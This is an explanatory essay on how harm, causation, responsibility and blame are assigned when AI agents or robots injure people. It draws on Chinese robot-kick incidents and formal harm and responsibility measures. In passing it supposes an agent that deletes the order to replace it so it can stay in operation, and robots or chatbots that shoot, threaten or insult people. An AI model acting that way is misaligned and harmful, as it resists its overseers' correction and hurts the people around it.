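# Assigning responsibility and harm when an AI agent hurts someone and its motives are disputed

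## Background: AI agents, the people behind them, and five explanations of a harmful act

On 1 June 2026 a humanoid robot kicked a boy in the stomach during a martial arts show at an amusement park in Urumqi, in the Xinjiang region of north-western China. Video shows the robot, wearing a blue clown wig, spin into a roundhouse kick and hit a boy standing close by, who doubles over in pain. The Online Citizen (2026), in *Humanoid robot kicks child during public performance in Xinjiang*, identified the robot as probably a G1, made by the Chinese company Unitree. It also cited a Shanghai Daily report that the boy was not seriously hurt, though his mother complained that the staff were slow to respond. His parents went to the police, according to TVB News's *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026). The injury could have been worse, since a G1 weighs roughly 70 pounds (32 kilograms), according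 to Futurism.

The exact cause of the kick remains unknown, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536*, the entry on this case in a public catalogue of harms involving AI. The entry also notes that there were no clear barriers between the robot and the children. Press accounts differ. The parents said that staff were operating the robot and that it was not autonomous, according to RT en Español's *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026), a short item from the Spanish service of Russia's state broadcaster. Lim (2026), in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, wrote that shows of this kind feature pre-programmed moves and that the boy had leaned in close. Both accounts could be true, since one person can program a kick and another can trigger it.

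People who watched the clip online had simpler theories, some of which NDTV collected in *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral*. One blamed the child for standing there. Another wrote, "That robot knew exactly what it was doing." A third asked who would be responsible if the robot had been autonomous. Courts and companies now have to take that question seriously, because AI systems increasingly act without a person steering them, and when one hurts somebody, the explanations conflict.

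A worse injury had already happened in Xiangyang, Hubei province, but it became national news only in August 2026. On 12 November 2025, a Unitree robot kicked a five-year-old girl in the face during her kindergarten's visit to the city's science museum. She lost four milk teeth, two of them during later treatment, and needed stitches in her lip. *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (紫牛新闻, 2026), a report from the Yangtse Evening Post's news service, covers the dispute. A museum manager said that the operator had misjudged the safe distance and "misoperated" the robot during a rehearsal. The girl's mother asked why anyone would start a spinning kick next to small children without a barrier. She also said that, more than nine months later, nobody had given the family the operator's training records or the robot's running logs.

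Anda Chuangzhan, the company that runs the museum, had offered the family 20,000 yuan as humanitarian aid rather than compensation, on top of medical costs. The family wanted 150,000 yuan. On 27 August the company announced a settlement but kept the terms private, the Yangcheng Evening News (羊城晚报) of Guangzhou reported in *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应* (2026).

### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is a system that takes actions towards a goal, in software or through a robot body, without a person approving each step. Most current agents run on a language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to produce a fitting continuation of any text it receives. A language model only produces text on its own, but it becomes an agent when someone connects it to a second program that carries out some of that text as commands.

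Suppose a traveller asks such a system to get a refund for a cancelled flight. The surrounding program gives the model the request and a list of available tools, such as opening a web page or sending an email. The model writes a command to open the airline's refund page. The program opens the page and adds its contents to the model's input, and the model writes the next command. This repeats until the model writes that the job is finished or somebody stops it. Many models also write out some reasoning before they act, which researchers call the chain of thought. This text may not include everything that drives the act.

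When an AI agent controls a robot, the model receives camera images and issues commands such as "walk to the table" or "pick up the cup". A separate controller turns each command into joint movements and corrects the robot's balance many times a second. In some newer robots, a single model turns the images into movements. In both designs, nobody writes out the movements in advance, and they depend on how the model interprets the scene.

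In a pre-programmed routine, an engineer stores a sequence of movements and the robot plays it back. The software that keeps the robot upright may be sophisticated, but it does not choose the kick, and unless someone has added a system to detect bystanders, the robot will continue the routine even if a child steps forward. The OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026), an AI-written summary in the organisation's AI incident monitor, describes a robot in a shopping mall that hit a child in the face with its arm and went on dancing. Under remote control, a person with a handset decides when the robot makes each move, or at least when it starts each stored sequence.

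On the available evidence, the robots in Urumqi and Xiangyang were replaying stored moves, following a handset, or both. If so, neither was an AI agent in the sense just given. They are still useful first examples because the people involved are much the same as those involved with a true agent, and because so many viewers saw intent in what was probably a stored kick.

### Developer, operator and user

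Three parties stand behind an agent. The developer is the company that builds and trains the model the agent runs on. The operator is the person or firm that sets up and runs a particular agent or robot; many statutes use "deployer" instead. The user is the person who gives the agent an instruction in a given case. One person can have two of these roles, as when a programmer sets up an agent at home and then tells it what to do.

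For robots, the list also includes a manufacturer, who may or may not have written the software that matters, and often a venue. In Xiangyang, Unitree made the robot, and Anda Chuangzhan ran it under a contract with the museum. An Anda Chuangzhan employee was at the controls, a role roughly like that of an agent's user. It is less clear who programmed the kick. Museums often buy Unitree's robots and have them reprogrammed for shows, according to the China Newsweek article *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (中国新闻周刊, 2026). When reporters asked Anda Chuangzhan whether it had reprogrammed the robot, it replied only that it provided operating services.

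Fa Liangrui, a lawyer whom 紫牛新闻 consulted, thought that Anda Chuangzhan would in principle be liable if its employee had made an error at work. Fa also thought that the museum still had a duty to keep visitors safe even though it had hired a contractor, and that the kindergarten's liability would depend on how well it had supervised the visit. The three organisations were already negotiating over their shares after a single kick by a robot under a person's control.

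The operators in this trade are often amateurs. A park manager told 中国新闻周刊 under a pseudonym that anyone who could afford a robot could enter the business, and that beginners learn to use the handset very easily. His own park keeps four trained operators and clears the crowd before big movements, but he admitted that the industry has no common standard and that such precautions depend entirely on each firm's conscience. The magazine also described a robot about 1.6 metres tall that left its preset path in a Chengdu shopping centre in February 2026 and knocked down an elderly spectator. As in Urumqi and Xiangyang, no physical barrier separated the robot from the public.

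### Four questions that people run together

After an injury like the one in Urumqi, people want to know whether someone was harmed, what caused the harm, whether anyone or anything intended it (and why), and who must answer for it. Answering one of these four questions does not answer the others, but the commenter who thought the robot knew what it was doing inferred intention directly from the harm.

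In Urumqi, a robot's foot hit a boy and hurt him, and only that harm is fully established. The robot's leg caused the injury, but a full account of the cause would also include the missing barrier, where the boy was standing, and whatever started the kick. The robot's intention is a guess, and nobody has publicly decided who must answer for the injury. In Xiangyang, the family and the company reached a settlement over the injury while the mother still lacked the records that might have explained it. A settlement is a bargain rather than a finding of fault, so it proves nothing about who was to blame, but this one shows that an injured family can sometimes get a result without anyone establishing the robot's motive.

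### Five explanations

When an agent does something harmful that nobody openly ordered, the explanations on offer nearly always come down to five.

- Malfunction: some part of the system fails to work as its makers designed it. A Unitree H1 flailed during a test and knocked over the computer controlling it because engineers had badly tuned the software that corrects its balance, according to the OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction*.
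- Instruction: the agent does what someone told it to do, whether or not that person foresaw the harm. The OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) describes a robot that kicked an engineer while mimicking human movements; if the mimicry was working properly, the kick was simply the movement it had to copy.
- Role-play: the agent produces the words or acts of a character because a prompt or situation calls for that character, as when a robot fired a BB gun at a man who had asked it to play a robot that wanted to shoot him.
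- Mistaken belief: the agent works as designed but has the facts wrong. A warehouse robot drives down an aisle that its map shows as empty, and a worker is kneeling there.
- A goal of the agent's own: the agent aims at something that nobody asked it to pursue. An agent in charge of a firm's servers deletes the order to replace it, because somewhere in training it acquired the aim of staying in operation.

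Footage rarely shows which explanation is right. On 7 September 2026, in the Chinese city of Shaoxing, a humanoid robot suddenly kicked the remote control out of its operator's hand during a routine test. The operator dodged a second kick. The scene resembles a film about rebellious machines, since the robot appeared to disarm the one person who could switch it off. According to RT en Español's *Un robot fuera de control protagoniza un momento insólito durante una prueba* (2026), the developers blamed a fault in the control system's feedback or a badly calibrated motion sensor. ChinaTechNews's *Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test* (2026), apparently about the same test, added that the robot was supposed to be mimicking human movements, so it may have copied a kick somebody had made. Its software may also have taken the space in front of it to be empty or, if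 a language model was in charge, someone may have asked it to act the rebel.

In all of these explanations, the robot's leg ends up in the same place. They differ over what happened beforehand inside the robot, or between the robot and the people giving it input, and a camera across the room records neither. But they are not equally likely. A robot cannot set out to destroy a remote control unless some part of its software represents the remote control and what it is for, and nothing in the reports suggests that the Shaoxing robot had such software. The developers' explanation is by far the best available, even though developers have obvious reasons to blame a bad sensor rather than a bad model.

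Some reports also mislead by using words that imply intent. The same OECD summary that traces the H1's movements to its balance software also says the robot "attacked" an engineer. NDTV reported that another robot tripped at a school sports day in Xinjiang and then "began throwing kung-fu kicks at the performers", which makes a machine thrashing on the ground sound as if it had picked its targets.

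The explanations can also combine. For example, an operator may order a kick because he misjudges the distance, and the robot may carry out the order correctly. To work out what happened, an investigator needs records of what the system received and what it did with it, which is what the Xiangyang mother asked for. In June 2026, Hong Kong lawmaker Wong Kam-fai asked whether the government would require robot developers to keep records of algorithmic decisions. The minister, TVB News reported, promised to monitor the technology closely and act as necessary, but he did not commit to requiring such records. Software agents usually leave far more text than a dancing robot does, but text does not always settle the dispute, as the intrusions by Anthropic's model Claude during tests showed.

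### Intention and motive

Intention and motive are different, though people often use the words interchangeably. An intention is what someone aims to bring about by an act, and a motive is the further reason they want it. For example, a woman throws a stone through the window of a parked car, intending to break the glass. Her motive may be to rescue a baby who is overheating on the back seat or to steal a handbag, but her intention is the same in both cases. If she was instead skimming stones across a pond and one flew off sideways and broke the window, she had no intention of breaking it, though the owner still needs a new one.

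In some situations, people give motive a lot of weight when they judge an act. Bystanders praise the rescuer and despise the thief. A judge may give a lighter sentence to someone who stole food for a hungry child than to someone who stole for fun, and in many countries a racist motive makes the sentence heavier. People also consider motive when deciding whether to trust the person again.

Motive matters little or not at all to other questions. It does not change whether the window is broken or who broke it. A good motive does not turn a deliberate act into an accident, so a man who steals to give to a hospital has still stolen. When harm comes from carelessness, people usually don't ask about motive. In Xiangyang, they needed to know whether a careful person would have started a kick there, not why the operator wanted the robot to kick.

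People disagree about whether a machine can have intentions or motives in the full human sense. Asking why it acted is still useful, because the remedy depends on the answer. If a sensor was badly calibrated, a technician can fix that robot. If an operator misjudged the distance, the firm can retrain the operator or put up a fence. But if the robot acted on a goal that its model acquired in training, every robot running on that model would have the same goal.

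## Harm, causation and shares of responsibility

The kick in Urumqi obviously harmed the boy. Theories of harm and causation become useful in less clear cases, such as when two machines were both about to hit the same person, or when several people each contributed to a single blow.

The usual starting point is the counterfactual comparative account, which says that an act harms a person if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, call it the most widely accepted definition. The kick harmed the boy because without it he would have gone home without a sore stomach. The comparison is with what would have happened, not with how the person was before. A care robot that gives a patient the right painkiller does not harm her, even if she feels worse in the evening than in the morning, because she would have felt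 worse still without the drug.

The definition ignores the intentions of the robot and everyone else, which is convenient when people disagree about the motive. But it fails in some fairly simple cases.

### Where the simple definition goes wrong

Suppose a warehouse robot swings its arm and breaks a worker's wrist. If it had stayed still, a second robot would have swung into the same spot half a second later and broken the wrist in the same way. The worker would have been no better off, so by the simple definition the first robot did not harm him. The second robot never touched him, so apparently neither robot harmed him, even though his wrist is broken.

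Philosophers call this pre-emption. According to Immerman, in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, the problem is so serious that some have suggested giving up the notion of harm altogether. One sceptic, Ben Bradley, imagines Batman dropping dead of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The heart attack made no difference to whether Batman survived, yet it surely harmed him. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, describe a military drone programmed to choose whether to bomb a camp that may hold either refugees or rebels who are about to massacre the refugees. Its software takes into account only the refugees' prospects and calculates that they have nothing to lose, so the drone bombs the camp, which turns out to be the refugees'. The simple definition supports the terrible defence that the bombing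 did not harm the refugees because they would have died anyway.

The definition also counts failures to help as harms. In Bradley's example, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin and then keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so by this definition Batman has harmed him, which sounds silly. *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* (2022) counts such cases among the most serious challenges to the account. If a delivery robot rolls past a man who has collapsed on the pavement, the definition implies that it harmed him, because he would have been better off if it had called an ambulance. The same is true of every other person and machine that passed him. A hospital monitoring agent that misses a failing heartbeat seems different, because watching the heartbeat is its job, but the simple definition treats it and the delivery robot alike.

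Suppose a security robot fires a pellet at a visitor and misses. If she hears it hit the wall and sleeps badly for a week, she is worse off than she would have been, so the shot harmed her, though less than a hit would have. Some philosophers reach the same answer without comparing her condition with how she would otherwise have been. Elizabeth Harman lists the states that count as harms, including pain, mental discomfort and disability, and fright fits on that list. According to Rabenberg's *Harm*, Seana Shiffrin defines harm as a condition that clashes sharply with a person's will, and a woman cowering behind a desk is in such a condition.

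But if the visitor was wearing headphones and never learned of the shot, she was not harmed on any of these accounts. That seems right, though many people will disagree because the pellet could have blinded her. The robot put her in danger, and somebody may have wronged her, but her eyes were not injured.

Defining harm by a list of bad states misses some harms. Richens and colleagues give the example of a thief who takes half of a lottery winner's jackpot. The winner is still rich and in no bad state, yet the thief has harmed her. A definition of harm therefore seems to need some comparison with what would have happened otherwise.

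### Causal models

The two best-known formal repairs both rely on a structural causal model. This is a list of the relevant facts, written as variables, with a rule for each one that gives its value from the values of others. For the two robots, three variables are enough:

- A is 1 if the first robot hits the worker and 0 if it does not.
- B is 1 if the second robot hits him. The rule is that B = 1 when A = 0, because the first blow knocks him out of the second robot's way.
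- W is 1 if his wrist breaks, which happens if A = 1 or B = 1.

To find out what would have happened, an analyst sets one variable by hand, ignoring its usual rule, and works out the others. Setting A to 0 removes the first blow, but B then equals 1, so W is still 1 and the injury still happens. The first blow therefore fails what lawyers call the but-for test, which an act passes only if the injury would not have happened without it.

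Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, two computer scientists, developed a more flexible test. While changing the suspected cause, the analyst may hold some other variables at their actual values. The second robot did not in fact hit the worker, so the analyst holds B at 0 and then sets A to 0. The wrist then does not break, so the first blow counts as a cause. In the version that Beckers and colleagues use, a cause must meet three conditions. First, the act and the outcome both happened. Second, a different act would have led to a different outcome, with some or no other variables held at their actual values. Third, the cause has no unnecessary parts, so "the robot swung its arm and beeped" does not count as the cause of the fracture.

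This only works if the model contains the right variables. A model with just "first robot swings", "second robot swings" and "wrist breaks" could not show which arm broke the wrist. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), a review of this approach, gives the example of two gunmen and one dead man, where the side on which the bullet entered settles the matter in court. For two robots, the deciding evidence might be a spike in one arm's motor current.

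### Two repaired definitions

Richens and colleagues keep the comparison but make the analyst say what the act is being compared with. The analyst names a default action, such as "do nothing" or "follow the clinical guidelines", and works out how much better off the person would have been if the agent had taken it:

harm = the average of max(0, U(default) − U(actual))

U measures how good an outcome is for the person. The average covers the outcomes the default might have had, given everything known about what actually happened. The "max(0, …)" sets the harm to zero in scenarios where the default would have been worse, so they don't offset scenarios where it would have been better.

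Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive, yet doctors prefer Treatment 1. If the default is no treatment, Treatment 1 harms nobody, because everyone who dies after it would have died anyway. Treatment 2 harms 10% of patients, because half of the 20% it kills would have recovered without treatment.

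To handle pre-emption, the analyst blocks one of the causal paths. The first robot's swing affected the wrist directly, and also indirectly by keeping the second robot from hitting the worker. The direct path alone gives what Richens and colleagues call the direct harm, a broken wrist, while the total harm across both paths is zero.

Beckers and colleagues use a default level of wellbeing in place of a default action. On their definition, an act harms a person if the outcome is worse for them than the default level, and if the act, as opposed to some alternative, caused that outcome instead of a better one. "Caused" here has Halpern's technical sense, which lets the definition handle the case of the two robots. Not getting golf clubs doesn't harm Robin, because he had no reason to expect any and so his default is to have none. If he were a professional golfer's caddy who had received new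 clubs every season for years, his default would include new clubs, and not getting them would count as harm.

Strict harm has the further condition that the alternative would not have turned out even worse. Suppose a self-driving car will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds, but its rules allow a human driver 10 seconds to take over, so it steers into the safety fence and injures its passenger, Bob. Doing nothing would have injured him far more. If those were the only two options, the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, and the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. Bob says he could have swerved around the obstacle if the car had alerted him. If he is right, the model should include that third option, and compared with it the car strictly harmed him. The definition does not settle the dispute, which is about whether Bob could have avoided the obstacle rather than what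 "harm" means.

A companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), defines the amount of harm as the default level or the value of the alternative outcome, whichever is lower, minus the value of what happened, with a minimum of zero. If being unhurt is worth 1 to Bob and hitting the fence is worth 0.5, the harm to him is 0.5.

Applying this method to the two treatments gives quite different figures. Beckers and colleagues compare Treatment 1 with Treatment 2 as well as with no treatment. Of the 20% who die after Treatment 1, four in five would have survived Treatment 2, so Treatment 1 harms 16% of patients. Treatment 2 harms all of the 20% it kills. Half of them would have died anyway, but they still count as harmed because the treatment pre-empted the disease.

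Richens and colleagues reply that freezing variables makes it too easy to find harm. In their counterexample, a soldier is drowning and his officer does not swim out to save him. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if there is a rescue attempt, and another will shoot him if there isn't. The second sniper shoots him. If the analyst freezes the first sniper at "did not shoot", a rescue would have succeeded, so the officer counts as having harmed the soldier by staying on the bank. Yet the soldier would have died whatever the officer did. The story is contrived, but it suggests that an act can meet Halpern's test for a cause without being harmful in any ordinary sense.

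### The choice of default

An obvious objection to both repairs is that whoever chooses the default decides what counts as harm. Suppose the maker of the hospital monitoring agent chooses "switched off" as the default. A missed alarm then harms no one, since a machine that was off would have missed it too. If the default is "works as advertised", the same missed alarm harms the patient. Beckers and colleagues raise a version of this objection against rival accounts, arguing that if the default is to treat nobody, a hospital that turns every patient away harms nobody.

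Richens and colleagues answer that "do nothing" is only one possible default. When a doctor neglects a patient whom the guidelines say to treat, the natural comparison is with treating the patient. But if a patient dies of an allergic reaction to a correctly prescribed drug, people want to know what the drug did, so the natural comparison is with not giving it. This is sensible, but the default then depends on the question, and a company's lawyers and an injured family will ask different questions.

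Beckers and colleagues accept that reasonable people can disagree about the default, and regard this as a strength. For example, an American waiter who gets no tip has a complaint that a waiter in much of Europe does not, although the customers did the same thing. Alastair Norcross goes further and thinks that, strictly speaking, an act only ever harms someone compared with a particular alternative. Eggleston's *Some Acts Really Harm* rejects this view and defends the plain statement that an act harmed a person. *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* takes a position between these two, counting only the alternatives relevant to the question at hand.

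The complaint about defaults is reasonable for golf clubs and tips, but it has little force when a robot kicks a child in the face, because under any defensible default she would have kept her teeth. The hard cases are mostly omissions, where a contract, manual or safety standard often sets the default. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* gives the example of a seat belt that breaks in a fatal crash. The belt can count as a cause of the death if it fell short of the legal standard, but if it met the standard, people blame the violence of the crash. The same reasoning separates the doctor who forgot to treat his patient from the 99 others in the hospital who also didn't treat him. Robot shows in China have no common standard, as one park manager admitted, so families there find it harder to prove what a careful operator would have done.

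### Degrees of responsibility

Most injuries have several causes. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern propose a measure of how much each one mattered. A factor's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the least number of other things that would have to change for the outcome to depend on that factor. If the factor was not a cause, its degree of responsibility is 0.

In an election won by 6 votes to 5, each winning voter has a degree of responsibility of 1, because any one of them could have changed the result. If the vote was 11–0, five others would have to switch before one voter's switch could change the result, so each voter has degree 1/6. This test is looser than the one described above because it lets the analyst change other factors as well as freeze them. Under the stricter test, a group of voters causes an 11–0 win, and each voter in the group is only part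 of that cause.

In an invented accident at a trade fair, a robot performed a spinning kick and hit a visitor. The venue manager had taken down the fence, and a technician had disabled the emergency stop, which would have halted the robot when someone came close. Either safeguard alone would have prevented the injury. Two commands to kick arrived at the same moment, one from a user's tablet and one from the show's scheduling software, and either was enough to trigger the kick. The robot could not have done the kick without a new software release, which needed approval from two of three reviewers and received it from all three.

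The missing fence and the disabled stop each have degree 1, because changing either one alone would have prevented the injury. The user's command has degree 1/2, because the scheduler's command would have triggered the kick anyway. One other thing therefore has to change (k = 1) before the user's command makes a difference. The scheduler's command also has degree 1/2, for the same reason. Each reviewer has degree 1/2 as well, because one of the other two would have to vote no before that reviewer's vote became decisive.

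If the scheduler's command had arrived a second late and the robot had ignored it, the command would not have been a cause, and its degree of responsibility would be 0. An investigator therefore needs a log that shows which command the robot carried out, not just the commands it received.

### Blame

Degrees of responsibility depend on the facts, including facts that nobody knew. Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility the actor should have expected, given the actor's beliefs before acting. To calculate it, one multiplies the degree of responsibility in each situation the actor thought possible by the probability of that situation, then adds up the results.

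Suppose the user at the trade fair thought there was a 10% chance that the kick would hit someone, and did not know about the scheduler. In the situations where somebody gets hit, the user's command is decisive and has degree 1. In the others it has degree 0. The degree of blame is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1

although the user's actual degree of responsibility was 1/2. If the user had known that the scheduler was about to send the same command, the figure would be 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.05. That is an awkward result, because someone who joins in a dangerous act hardly seems half as bad for knowing that another person, or a program, was going to do it anyway.

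An agent can have full responsibility for a harm and no blame for it. In a firing squad of ten where one unknown rifle holds a live bullet, the marksman with that rifle has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each has degree of blame 1/10 if they all think the bullet is equally likely to be in any rifle. A small child who pulls a trigger out of curiosity and kills his father has degree of responsibility 1, but degree of blame 0 if he had no idea what would happen.

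A lawyer might object that what the user believed is irrelevant. Suppose a sign by the stage warned that the fence was down and the stop was off, and anyone who read it would have put the risk at 80%. Based on those beliefs, the blame is 0.8. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who did not know about a drug's well-documented side effects, and they accept that a court may care more about what he should have known. The formula works with either set of beliefs, but it does not determine which set a court should use.

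It also works with beliefs formed after the event, which is useful when nobody can tell whether a particular act caused the harm. In another of their examples, a farmer's insecticide raises the local risk of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. If a neighbour then catches a cold, the chance that the spraying was responsible is one in three, so the farmer's share of a $300 cold is $100. An operator whose neglected maintenance raised the risk of a fall from 20% to 30% would likewise be responsible for a third of the harm if someone fell.

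Neither measure depends on what the actor intended. Chockler and Halpern left intentions out on purpose, and say that capturing them would take a fuller model of motivation and preferences. An investigator can therefore compute both figures for the user at the trade fair without knowing whether the user wanted to hurt the visitor, but computing blame requires knowing what the user believed or ought to have believed.

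### From degrees to shares

These degrees are not shares of a whole, so they need not add up to 1. At the trade fair they add up to 4.5. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. A voter in a 1–0 election and a winning voter in a 100–99 election both have degree 1, though the second might fairly say that a hundred people caused the result.

They suggest weights for cases where one contribution is bigger than another. Suppose one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch, another dumps 100, and it collapses. With weights, the first person's degree of responsibility is 900/1,000 and the second's is 100/1,000. But their example contains a slip. They let the porch hold 999 pounds, so neither load could have broken it alone, and both people have degree 1 whatever the weights. The weights work as intended only if either load alone could break the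 porch.

*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) raises a different objection. In its example, players 1 and 3 form one decisive pair and players 2 and 3 form another. All three players get a degree of responsibility of 1/2, even though player 3 belongs to both pairs.

The main alternative is the Shapley value, a rule that economists use to split costs and profits. Applied to the trade fair, it starts with nothing wrong and adds the seven factors one at a time, in a random order, until the injury happens. A factor's share is the proportion of all possible orders in which adding it makes the injury happen. Seven factors can occur in 5,040 orders, and adding the missing fence makes the injury happen in 1,608 of them, or 31.9%.

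| Factor | Other changes needed (k) | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fence | 0 | 1 | 31.9% |
| Disabled stop | 0 | 1 | 31.9% |
| User's command | 1 | 1/2 | 5.2% |
| Scheduler's command | 1 | 1/2 | 5.2% |
| Each of the three reviewers' votes | 1 | 1/2 | 8.6% |

These shares add up to 100%, apart from rounding. The simpler formula treats the reviewers and the two commands alike, but here each reviewer has a larger share than each command because the release needed two votes and the kick needed only one command. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) recommends determining the whole group's blame first and then dividing it this way. It cites a proof that this is the only rule that distributes the whole amount, treats equal contributors equally, and never lowers the share of someone whose contribution grows.

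*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) extends the method to cases involving chance. Two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction, and neither brakes, so they crash. If the first car had braked, it would still have failed to stop 20% of the time, and the second would have failed 60% of the time. Even if both had braked, they would have crashed with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. That risk is attributed to the snow, which leaves 0.88 to divide between the cars. The first car's decision not to brake raises the risk from 0.12 to 0.6 if the other car brakes, and from 0.2 to 1 if it doesn't. The average of those two increases is 0.64. The same calculation for the second car gives 0.24. The first car bears more responsibility because its better grip made braking more likely to prevent the crash.

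*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) takes a different approach, without the arithmetic. Burgess argues that whoever chose to accept an input and act on it is responsible. A language model may suggest something reckless, but the program that carries out the suggestion could have refused it, and the agent's owner is ultimately responsible for what the agent does. This approach has the practical benefit of giving the victim someone to approach. However, it is too crude for the trade fair case, because it points to the robot's owner and overlooks the venue manager who took down the fence. Burgess does accept that a complicated case will probably end in a compromise among several parties, and that negligence earlier in the chain could shift the balance.

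Courts divide compensation by their own rules, so these figures do not show what each party would owe. Under those rules, one wrongdoer's liability does not necessarily shrink because there was another.

### Whether harm depends on motive

Two stories seem to show that harm depends on more than causal structure. In the first, Bob has $2 in his pocket and two thieves are following him. Alice steals $1, which puts Bob on his guard and stops Eve, the better thief, from taking both dollars. In the second, Eve is about to torture Bob to death. Alice is too far away to save him, so she shoots him, and he dies painlessly. The causal structure is the same in both stories, since Alice does something bad to Bob that prevents something worse. Yet most people would say that Alice harmed Bob in the first story, and many hesitate to say so in the second.

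Richens and colleagues explain the difference by Alice's reasons for acting. She fired to prevent the torture, so the morally relevant figure is the total harm, which is zero. As a thief, she wanted only the dollar, so the relevant figure is the direct harm. On this view, motive matters because it determines whether to use total or direct harm.

But motive doesn't change the direct harm or the total harm. Suppose Alice shot Bob out of spite and had no idea that Eve was there. The direct harm is still Bob's death, and the total harm is still zero because Eve would have done worse. Only our opinion of Alice changes. The stories are better understood as about justification, and we can use the distinction between harm and strict harm to describe the second one without mentioning Alice's reasons.

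The same goes for a robot that shoves a pedestrian out of the path of a forklift and breaks her wrist. Engineers may argue over whether it was protecting her or had lost its balance, but either way the shove caused the injury and kept the forklift from crushing her.

A victim's beliefs about motive can add to the harm. A worker who thinks a robot meant to hit her may be afraid to return, while one who blames a faulty sensor may not be. The first worker's extra fear is equally real if she is mistaken.

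Intention also affects whom the law treats as a cause. In an example from *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Anne carelessly spills petrol and Bob throws a cigarette into it. If Bob was careless too, Anne's spill is a cause of the fire. If he acted maliciously, the law no longer counts her as a cause, because his deliberate act came in between. An operator who left out a fence might likewise argue that an AI agent's deliberate attack came in between. That argument depends on the agent being capable of a deliberate act, so the operator would have to prove something about the agent's mind to avoid responsibility.

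### Being harmed and being wronged

To wrong someone is to violate a right of theirs or a duty owed to them. People often suffer harm and wrong together, but either can occur alone. A doctor who prescribes the right drug to a patient with an undetectable allergy harms her without wronging her. A landslide can harm a village without wronging anyone, which is why Beckers and colleagues say that harm, unlike blame, need not have a moral side. The pellet did not harm the visitor in headphones, but if the operator had loaded the robot and left it unattended in a public lobby, he wronged her by exposing her to the risk of injury.

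A machine can harm people. Whether it can wrong them depends on whether it can have duties, and many philosophers would say it can't. The people who build or run it have duties either way. If the company in Xiangyang owed the girl's mother the records she asked for, it wronged her by withholding them, even though that didn't make the girl's injury worse.

The distinction is most useful for words. AI agents produce a great deal of text, some of it abusive or false, and they may mean nothing by it.

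Defamation is the easiest case. Suppose an agent that runs background checks for landlords falsely reports that a woman has a conviction for arson. The landlord believes the report and lets the flat to someone else. She is worse off whether the model confused her with another person or had no internal representation of her. The damage depends on whether someone believed the report and acted on it. Whether anyone wronged her depends on how carefully the people who built and sold the service had checked it.

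Threats are harder, because a threat normally announces an intention. Suppose a household robot tells its owner that it is going to push her down the stairs. Even if the robot has no intentions, her fear is reasonable because, unlike a parrot saying the same words, it can push her. To reassure her, an engineer would have to show that the robot's words have no bearing on what its arms do next, and a general argument that machines lack minds would not show that. If she gives the robot her bank password to make it stop and loses money as a result, its words caused that loss whether or not it intended anything by them.

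An insult depends most on what the speaker means, because it hurts largely by expressing contempt. A random letter generator that prints a rude word has not insulted anyone. A language model that calls a customer stupid may not have insulted her either, if there is no contempt behind the word. But it can still humiliate her in front of a queue of people, and a lonely teenager whom a chatbot calls worthless may feel hurt for weeks. If the shop's manager has already had three complaints about the agent and leaves it running, the customer also has reason to be angry with the manager.

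## Intention and motive in machines

Whether a machine has insulted someone or attacked them deliberately depends partly on what it meant, so it matters what it takes for a machine to mean to hurt someone. Driving into a man is not enough to show that a delivery robot meant to hurt him, since a runaway shopping trolley can do the same without intending anything. Philosophers disagree about what more the robot would need, and some lawyers think that no current machine has it.

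### Three views of machine intention

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that the easiest way to predict a chess computer is to ignore its circuits and ask what a player who wanted to win would do. He called this way of explaining behaviour the intentional stance. Interpretationists hold that having an intention is just being a system that this kind of explanation fits. In Lederman and Mahowald's (2024) formulation, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. This condition does not require consciousness or even intelligence, so very simple creatures can meet it. It also offers an easy explanation of how language models can use new names to refer to new things, which a machine that only passed on what people had already written should not be able to do.

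If behaviour is what counts, experiments can look for it. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, told an AI agent to build a small web server with a login, then sabotaged the job while it worked, using missing software, blocked files, port conflicts and corrupted settings. Over fifty trials, the agent rarely repeated a failed command. Instead it tried another route, sometimes switching to a different programming language. It never swapped the task for an easier one, even when it gave up. It succeeded most often when all four kinds of sabotage were present at once, apparently because small fixes would not work and it had to start again with a new design.

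Courts often infer a person's purpose from this sort of persistence, and the results are good evidence that the agent was trying to produce a working server. But it had been told to build one, so the experiment cannot show whether an agent ever adopts a goal that nobody gave it, which is usually what people want to know after an unexplained injury.

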